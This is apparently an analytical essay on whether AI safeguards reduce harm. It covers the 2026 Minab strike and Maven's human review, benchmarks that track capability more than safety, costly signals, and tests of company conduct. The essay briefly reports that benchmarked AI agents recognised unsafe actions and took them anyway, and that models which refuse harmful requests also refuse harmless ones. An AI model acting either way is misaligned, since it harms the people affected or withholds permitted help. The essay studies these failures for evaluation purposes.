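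On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead. President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us," according to AP (2026). But The New York Times (2026) had reported in March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with its own sources. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so public accounts of the cause come from press reports, mostly based on unnamed sources.

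All the main accounts involve outdated intelligence about the site, which was next to or part of a military base. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and the article noted that reviewers who relied on old data and did not compare new satellite photos with earlier ones had no obvious reason to question the target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note because the military's systems did not share information. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said the targeting platform had warned users to recheck old intelligence, but the users ignored the warnings for "expediency".

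Bloomberg's account gives AI a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with old satellite images and staff cuts, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). That headline goes further than the officials did. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

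These accounts could all be true. Maven could have recommended the site because of an old database entry, and a hurried reviewer could have approved it. But the accounts have different implications for human review. If the reviewers saw only old data, reading it more carefully would not have saved the school. If they dismissed a warning, the software's safeguard worked and they overruled it.

Nobody has publicly established who approved the Iran school strike, or how. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school and whether a human had verified the target, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October he believed a human had made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The New York Times reported that Claude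 helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Amodei's statement may be correct, but it leaves out what the person saw, how long they had and how often such reviewers reject a target. The claim that the promise of human control made Maven acceptable to the Pentagon is also only an inference, since there is no public evidence of what the Pentagon would have done without that promise.

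An earlier strike shows how software can shape a decision that a human formally makes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven was introduced there. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so this does not show that Maven caused the increase, but it does not support the hope that AI would make strikes safer for civilians.

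By November, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) presented as preparation for a divided Washington. Features that protect civilians could save lives, but Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for them. Lewis thought that checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

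### Borrowed safety terms

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), writing about military AI more broadly, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have borrowed the terms of safety engineering without its strict requirements. In older fields such as nuclear power, society first decides how much risk to accept, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. Their safety case covers one system, one use and one operating environment. AI developers use "safety case" for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". "Red-teaming" once meant staging a realistic attack to test an organisation's defences, but AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful answers. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that the familiar words will lead officials to approve military systems that do not meet military standards.

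The older standards require a numerical measure of reliability, which promises of human review usually lack. On one scale that the paper reproduces, a safety function at the lowest level must work at least 90 percent of the time when needed, and at the highest level more than 99.99 percent. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave the right rating only 46 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The comparison is rough because engineers designed the scale for equipment, but an agency that relies on a reviewer ought to know how often the reviewer catches mistakes.

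Khlaaf and Myers West document the change in vocabulary well, with quotes from the developers' own frameworks. They have less evidence that it displaced stricter standards. Their nearest example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that evaluated the general capabilities of AI models instead of starting from traditional safety practice, but they do not show that the developers' language caused that choice. Maven doesn't fit the argument well either, because the US military was using it by December 2017, years before AI developers published safety frameworks. Claude's later addition to Maven could fit better, but no public record shows that Anthropic's safety work persuaded the Pentagon to use Claude.

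Open hostility to safety rules is a simpler explanation for lax standards in the war on Iran. NPR (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut a Pentagon office for preventing accidental strikes on civilians, and had complained about "stupid rules of engagement". Officials who openly reject such restrictions do not need borrowed safety terms to get around them. Khlaaf and Myers West note that Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and they argue that developers' loose use of the word made it easier to dismiss. That is possible, but Vance's remark fits open hostility just as well. A military approval that accepted a developer's safety case in place of the usual standard would be better evidence for their argument.

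## How to tell a substantive safeguard from a legitimating one

Whether a safeguard lowers total harm depends on how often harm occurs, how often people use the system, and what would have happened to them if they had not used it. An outside observer needs all three figures, with and without the safeguard. Developers seldom publish more than a rate of harm, such as OpenAI's figure for unsuitable replies in sensitive conversations. Without the other figures, observers have to rely on weaker evidence, such as test scores and the company's conduct.

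### Counting harm and use

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays people's bills and occasionally pays a fraudster. In January, the company adds a check on every payee in Portugal and advertises it there. Greece doesn't get the check until July. The table gives invented monthly figures.

| | Payments | Payments to fraudsters | Frauds per 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, before January | 100,000 | 50 | 5 |
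| Portugal, after January | 300,000 | 90 | 3 |
| Greece, before January | 100,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Greece, after January | 120,000 | 60 | 5 |

The check cuts frauds from 5 to 3 in every 10,000 payments. But Portuguese customers now use the agent three times as much, so frauds rise from 50 a month to 90. Use also grew by a fifth in Greece, so Portugal would probably have had about 60 frauds a month without the check. The check and its advertising therefore added about 30 a month. A 40 percent cut in the fraud rate breaks even when use rises to 1.67 times what it would otherwise have been, and here it rose to 2.5 times.

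The net effect depends on how people would otherwise have made the 180,000 extra payments. If they would have typed in the payee's details themselves, and 1 in 10,000 such payments goes to a fraudster, the agent prevented 18 frauds and the net increase is 12. The company cannot get the fraud rate for typed payments from its records, which cover only payments made through the agent. Banks could count every fraud in Portugal, however the customer paid, and that total would include the displaced harm. But if the country has 2,000 frauds a month, the total will typically vary by about 45 by chance, so an increase of 12 a month would be hard to detect even after a year.

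The comparison with Greece relies on a staggered rollout, in which countries get a safeguard at different times. Cohen and Einav used the same design to compare American states that passed seat-belt laws in different years. It can capture all of the safeguard's effects within a country, including new customers, banks that start to accept the agent, and a regulator that drops an inquiry. It fails if the company chose Portugal first because demand was already rising there, since growth that was coming anyway would look like an effect of the check. It also fails if Greeks read about the check and start using the agent before the check reaches Greece. With only a few countries, one unusual event can distort the result, and a regulator may take longer to respond than the six months before Greece gets the check.

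The company could instead leave a randomly chosen 5 percent of its Portuguese users without the check. Because chance decides who gets the check, this is the best way to measure its effect on harm per use. The comparison can also show whether existing customers use the agent more when they have the check. But it misses everyone who signed up because of the advertisement, who may account for most of the extra payments. It can also overstate the benefit, because users in the unprotected group who have seen the advertisement may assume they have the check, stop looking at payees themselves, and lose more money than before.

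The company could separate the effect of the check from the effect of the reassurance by varying both what users get and what it tells them, much as the French sunscreen trial gave the same cream two different labels. Deceiving people about their protection would be hard to justify when money or health is at stake, and so would withholding a safeguard already known to work. A temporary control group is easier to defend if the company cannot supply the safeguard to everyone at once.

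The easiest design compares harm and use before and after the safeguard. Outsiders can sometimes do this without the company's help, and it shows whether use grew by more than the break-even factor, but not why. In Portugal, it would attribute 40 extra frauds to the check instead of 30. The tests of ChatGPT for Teens had a similar weakness, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

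All three designs can miss the developer's own response. If the company lets its agent take out loans because of the check, customers in every country may get the new ability, even where the check is absent. Since one company is making one decision, there is no comparison group. The best evidence would be a dated record of what managers planned to do if the check failed its tests, written before they knew the results. An auditor could then compare the plan with what the managers did.

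The new state AI laws will supply some of the missing figures. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents, and the audits that Illinois requires from 2028 could show whether developers follow their own frameworks. But most fraudulent payments and dieting tips will fall below the threshold for a critical incident, and the audits won't count uses or establish what people would have done instead. Without the number of uses, a rise from ten incidents to fifteen could mean that models are more dangerous, or that they are safer but used twice as much. It could also mean that developers have become better at noticing incidents.

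### What benchmark scores measure

When harm counts are missing, developers often cite benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. A new model may beat the old one on a safety benchmark simply because it is better at answering questions. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warned that researchers could raise a safety score by making a model more capable in general, which might make it more dangerous in other ways. They treated risk as a product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A chemical plant, for example, can reduce hazard by using less toxic chemicals, exposure by moving away from homes, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. Wider deployment increases exposure, which testing a model on its own does not measure.

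In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how many safety benchmarks had this problem. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. This average, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer behaviour, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

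| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
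| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general capability correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A developer could improve its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model, then advertise the gain as progress in safety. The larger model would probably also know more about biological weapons, so its total risk could rise.

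The scoring rule can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy across language models, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20.

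An improvement can still be useful when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer medical myths will mislead fewer patients, even if the improvement comes from using a larger model, but the improvement isn't evidence of a separate safeguard. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

Commenters on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study by some of the same researchers, raised two useful objections. One said that newer models tend to be both more capable and better protected, so a correlation may reflect the history of AI development rather than a flaw in the benchmark. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models with unusually strong safeguards. Writing for himself, adamk accepted that the correlations depend on the choice of models and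 may not last. Another commenter said that a correlation ignores the size of the improvement. If every model scores between 60 and 61, capability may predict the ranking perfectly, but the difference is too small to advertise as a breakthrough.

Testing the same model with and without the safeguard avoids much of this problem, because a better score is then harder to attribute to a larger model. Ren and colleagues doubt that the field will follow such a rule, since researchers have ignored similar ones before. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design.

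Later work supports the general warning but complicates it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 in its main analysis. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety property often ranked the models differently. For example, one popular bias test asks which of two people is strong when the text does not say. A model can get this wrong because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and models' accuracy on this test matched their rank on reasoning tests more closely than their rank on other bias tests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The paper cautions that two valid tests may disagree because a word like "bias" covers several different things.

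A high score can also require no judgement. R-Judge asks a model to read records of an AI agent's actions and decide whether they were unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The model that ranked safest of 18 on AgentHarm recognised only 4 percent of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. A model may also do well on AgentHarm because it is too weak to finish the task. In a small sample of seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm seemed to be worse at recognising harmless records, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers tested 18.

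In several of the benchmarks reviewed in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), agents recognised an unsafe action and took it anyway, so showing that a model recognises danger does not show that it will avoid it. Even a good benchmark measures behaviour in a test. To better estimate real harm, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 percent of self-harm requests and 4.9 percent of hateful ones. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations, so the expected number of failures per million requests was about 11 for self-harm and 69 for hate.

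This calculation needs updating whenever a safeguard changes what people ask. If parents trust a chatbot more after an announcement, more children may tell it about self-harm, and the old figure will understate the number of failures. The calculation also leaves out harm that moves elsewhere. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) partly addresses this by proposing to measure "uplift", meaning how much more harm a person could do with an AI system than without it. A filter that blocks instructions available in any library does little to reduce uplift, however many requests it refuses.

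### What a careless company would not pay for

If the figures are missing, an observer can look at what a company gives up. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence argued that a degree could tell employers something about a job applicant even if it taught the applicant nothing, provided that less able people found it harder to get. Economists call such an action a costly signal. Let G be what a company gains when people believe that its safeguards are good. A signal distinguishes careful companies from careless ones only if

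cost to a careful company < G < cost to a careless company.

A high price is not enough to show that a safeguard is substantive. If two companies can each commission a safety report for £2 million, and each gains £50 million by doing so, both will commission one, and the report won't help anyone tell which company is careful. *Hidden Characteristics III*, a set of lecture notes, argues that good companies send a signal because they "can better afford to be wasteful". Such a signal may protect nobody, as when a company delays a product only to prove that it can.

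A promise to pay for accidents can satisfy the condition. Suppose a regulator's approval is worth £50 million a year to each company. The careful company expects 10 serious failures a year and the careless one 100. A promise to pay £1 million per failure would cost the careful company £10 million and the careless one £100 million, so only the careful company gains by making it. Any sum between £500,000 and £5 million per failure has the same effect. If the sum is lower, the careless company gains too, and if it is higher, neither does.

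*Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models a similar pledge by companies that keep people ready to step in when AI fails, and finds that insurance can make the pledge uninformative. An insurer that covers the damages without inspecting the companies charges careful and careless ones the same premium. The pledge then costs both the same, so customers can't use it to tell them apart. If the insurer inspects the companies and charges the careless ones more, customers can still learn from the pledge.

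Signals can also stop working as markets grow. If approval becomes worth £200 million, the careless company will promise to pay £1 million per failure. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) models a market in which sellers' own descriptions of their quality stop being reliable once the gain from lying is large enough. Outside certification can still separate good sellers from bad ones, but only because the model assumes that bad sellers cannot get a certificate. Responsible Care did not meet that condition for pollution, since its auditors could certify a plant with high emissions.

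Documents are probably also becoming weaker signals. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who produce work to prove their ability. AI can help weaker producers more than stronger ones, which makes imitation easier and can leave the audience unable to tell the two apart. By the same reasoning, a long and polished safety framework means less when an AI system can draft one in an afternoon.

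CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. A company can bind itself with a public promise, spend money it can't recover on something such as a testing facility, take on continuing costs such as regular verification, or spend money it may later recover, for example on making its models easier to interpret. Anthropic's original promise to pause bound the company only as long as breaking or changing the promise carried a heavy penalty. A testing facility is expensive whether or not a company is careful, so a rich but careless company can build one too. Continuing verification is a more promising signal because a careless company is more likely to fail each inspection.

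*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the question of how a signal's meaning changes once companies have an incentive to send it. Publishing a safety framework was informative when few developers did it. The new state laws require large developers to publish one, whatever they think of its contents.

### Compliance on paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left much of its meaning open. In a 1992 study of 346 organisations, she argued that employers created equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which she called symbolic structures, partly to show attention to the law while keeping control over how much they changed. In 2011, she and her colleagues published an analysis of 1,024 federal court opinions, which showed that judges had become more likely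 over time to treat such structures as evidence of compliance without examining whether they worked.

Courts and regulators could likewise come to treat an AI developer's safety framework as proof of safety. Developers would then have helped set the standard by which others judge them. But some symbolic structures do have an effect. In 2006, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly reported on 708 American workplaces and found that making particular people responsible for diversity led to larger gains in the number of women and Black people in management than training meant to reduce managers' prejudice. A safety team is therefore some evidence of a substantive safeguard, especially if it has a defined job and the authority to do it.

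Courts can also reject an industry's own standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's owners were held liable for not having a working radio, although tugboats commonly sailed without one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The paper argues that voluntary AI standards could carry similar weight in negligence cases, but that developers' secrecy makes their practices hard to verify. It also cites research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, officials regulating nuclear power in Japan followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety.

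An audit can expose such a gap if the auditor has a reason to report it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a study published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment made several changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most. The auditors also measured pollution directly, whereas someone auditing an AI company may only be able to check whether it followed its procedures.

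### Six tests of conduct

The reasoning about costly signals suggests several tests an observer can apply to a company. None is conclusive, because a careless company can sometimes pass and a careful one can fail.

**Has the safeguard ever stopped or shrunk a release?** A safeguard that blocks a launch costs its developer money, and should cost a careless developer more because its models will fail more often. But a company can also hold back an unfinished or unprofitable model and call the delay caution. A careful developer that builds its safeguards early may never have to delay a release. Total harm can also rise even if a safeguard passes this test, because the developer starts selling the model once the safeguard is finished.

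**Can outsiders test the safeguard and publish the results?** A careless company has more to fear from outside testing, but it can still pass by giving testers a narrow task it knows the safeguard can handle, or by changing the model after they leave. A company with a good filter against biological weapons may fail because publishing the details would help people get around the filter. It could let trusted experts test the filter in private and publish only the success rate, which would be safer but weaker evidence.

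**Does the company scale back deployment when the safeguard fails?** Withdrawing a product when its safeguards fail, like promising to pay damages, costs a company more if they fail often. A company could pretend to meet this test by withdrawing a minor feature with great publicity and quietly restoring it a month later. A careful company might keep a product on sale after a failure because it can fix the fault within hours, or because users would switch to something worse. If OpenAI closed every teenage account, for example, some teenagers would give a false birth date and lose the protections that work.

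**Does expansion follow measured performance or the announcement?** In the Portuguese example, the test is whether payments jumped when the advertisement appeared or after the company published fraud figures. A company that waits for results can still be unsafe if the trial was too short. Drivers using partial automation, for example, became less attentive only after weeks of use. Expanding before the results are in can be right when the alternative is clearly dangerous, and customers may rush to use a product after an announcement even if the company asked them to wait.

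**Is the public's belief in the safeguard close to its measured effect?** People who overestimate a safeguard are likely to use the system too much. Only overestimates should count against a company, because a product can be safe even when people underestimate its safeguard. Even accurate beliefs don't guarantee safety, since use can still grow past the break-even factor.

**Do thresholds move as models approach them?** A threshold does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Companies can avoid having to move a threshold by setting it so high or vague that no model ever reaches it. A careful company may have to move a threshold after learning that the original test measured the wrong thing. Its explanation is more convincing if it published the problem with the test before a valuable model came close to failing.

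### Four safeguards compared

The table applies these questions to four safeguards. For Responsible Care, a "release" means chemical production, and for human review it means using a tool's recommendations. "Unknown" means no public evidence settles the question.

| Test | Responsible Care | ChatGPT for Teens | Filters that gate model release | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has it stopped or shrunk a release? | No known case | Partly: OpenAI delayed its adult mode while it worked on age prediction | Yes: Anthropic held back Mythos-class models from general release | Sometimes: child-welfare staff overrode wrong scores. Unknown for Maven |
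| Can outsiders test it and publish? | Yes, because the law made plants report emissions | Yes: outsiders tested more than 4,000 prompts | Partly: the company decides whether its filters are good enough | Sometimes: researchers studied child-welfare staff, but Maven's records are secret |
| Does deployment contract when it fails? | No known case | No known case | Partly: Anthropic paused new general releases | Unknown |
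| Does expansion follow performance? | Little sign of any expansion | OpenAI began enrolling teenagers before the outside results. Effect on use unknown | Partly: companies cite their own tests | Often not: a court allowed COMPAS despite doubts about its accuracy |
| Does belief match the measured effect? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Do thresholds move? | It had no numerical targets for pollution | No published threshold | Yes: Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised theirs | Usually there is none |

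Adding up the favourable answers would be misleading. Responsible Care does well on outside testing, but the tests of its effect on pollution were unfavourable. Filters that gate release have the best evidence of real sacrifice, since Anthropic gave up months of general sales, but they also have the clearest record of moving thresholds. Both may happen because the filters delay products, which gives the company a reason to weaken them that it wouldn't have if they never delayed anything.

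It is also open to dispute whether OpenAI would scale back ChatGPT for Teens if its safeguards failed. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to pause its marketing. Tom Siegel, the institute's director, told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that the institute was recommending that teenagers not use the product. OpenAI disputed the findings, so continuing to offer teen mode does not prove that it ignored a failure it had accepted. Repeating the alert test on accounts that had been linked for several days would answer OpenAI's main objection.

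No one has answered the question about public belief for any of the four safeguards, although it may be the cheapest to investigate. Researchers could ask parents how many of ten newly linked accounts would send an alert if a teenager wrote about suicide for half an hour, then compare their answers with test results. They could also ask voters how often a human reviewer catches a wrong target, though the military would have to release the true figure for comparison. Running the same survey before and after an announcement would show whether beliefs had changed. Asking the same parents whether they had since allowed ChatGPT, or started to check on their children less, would show whether the change in belief had affected their behavior.
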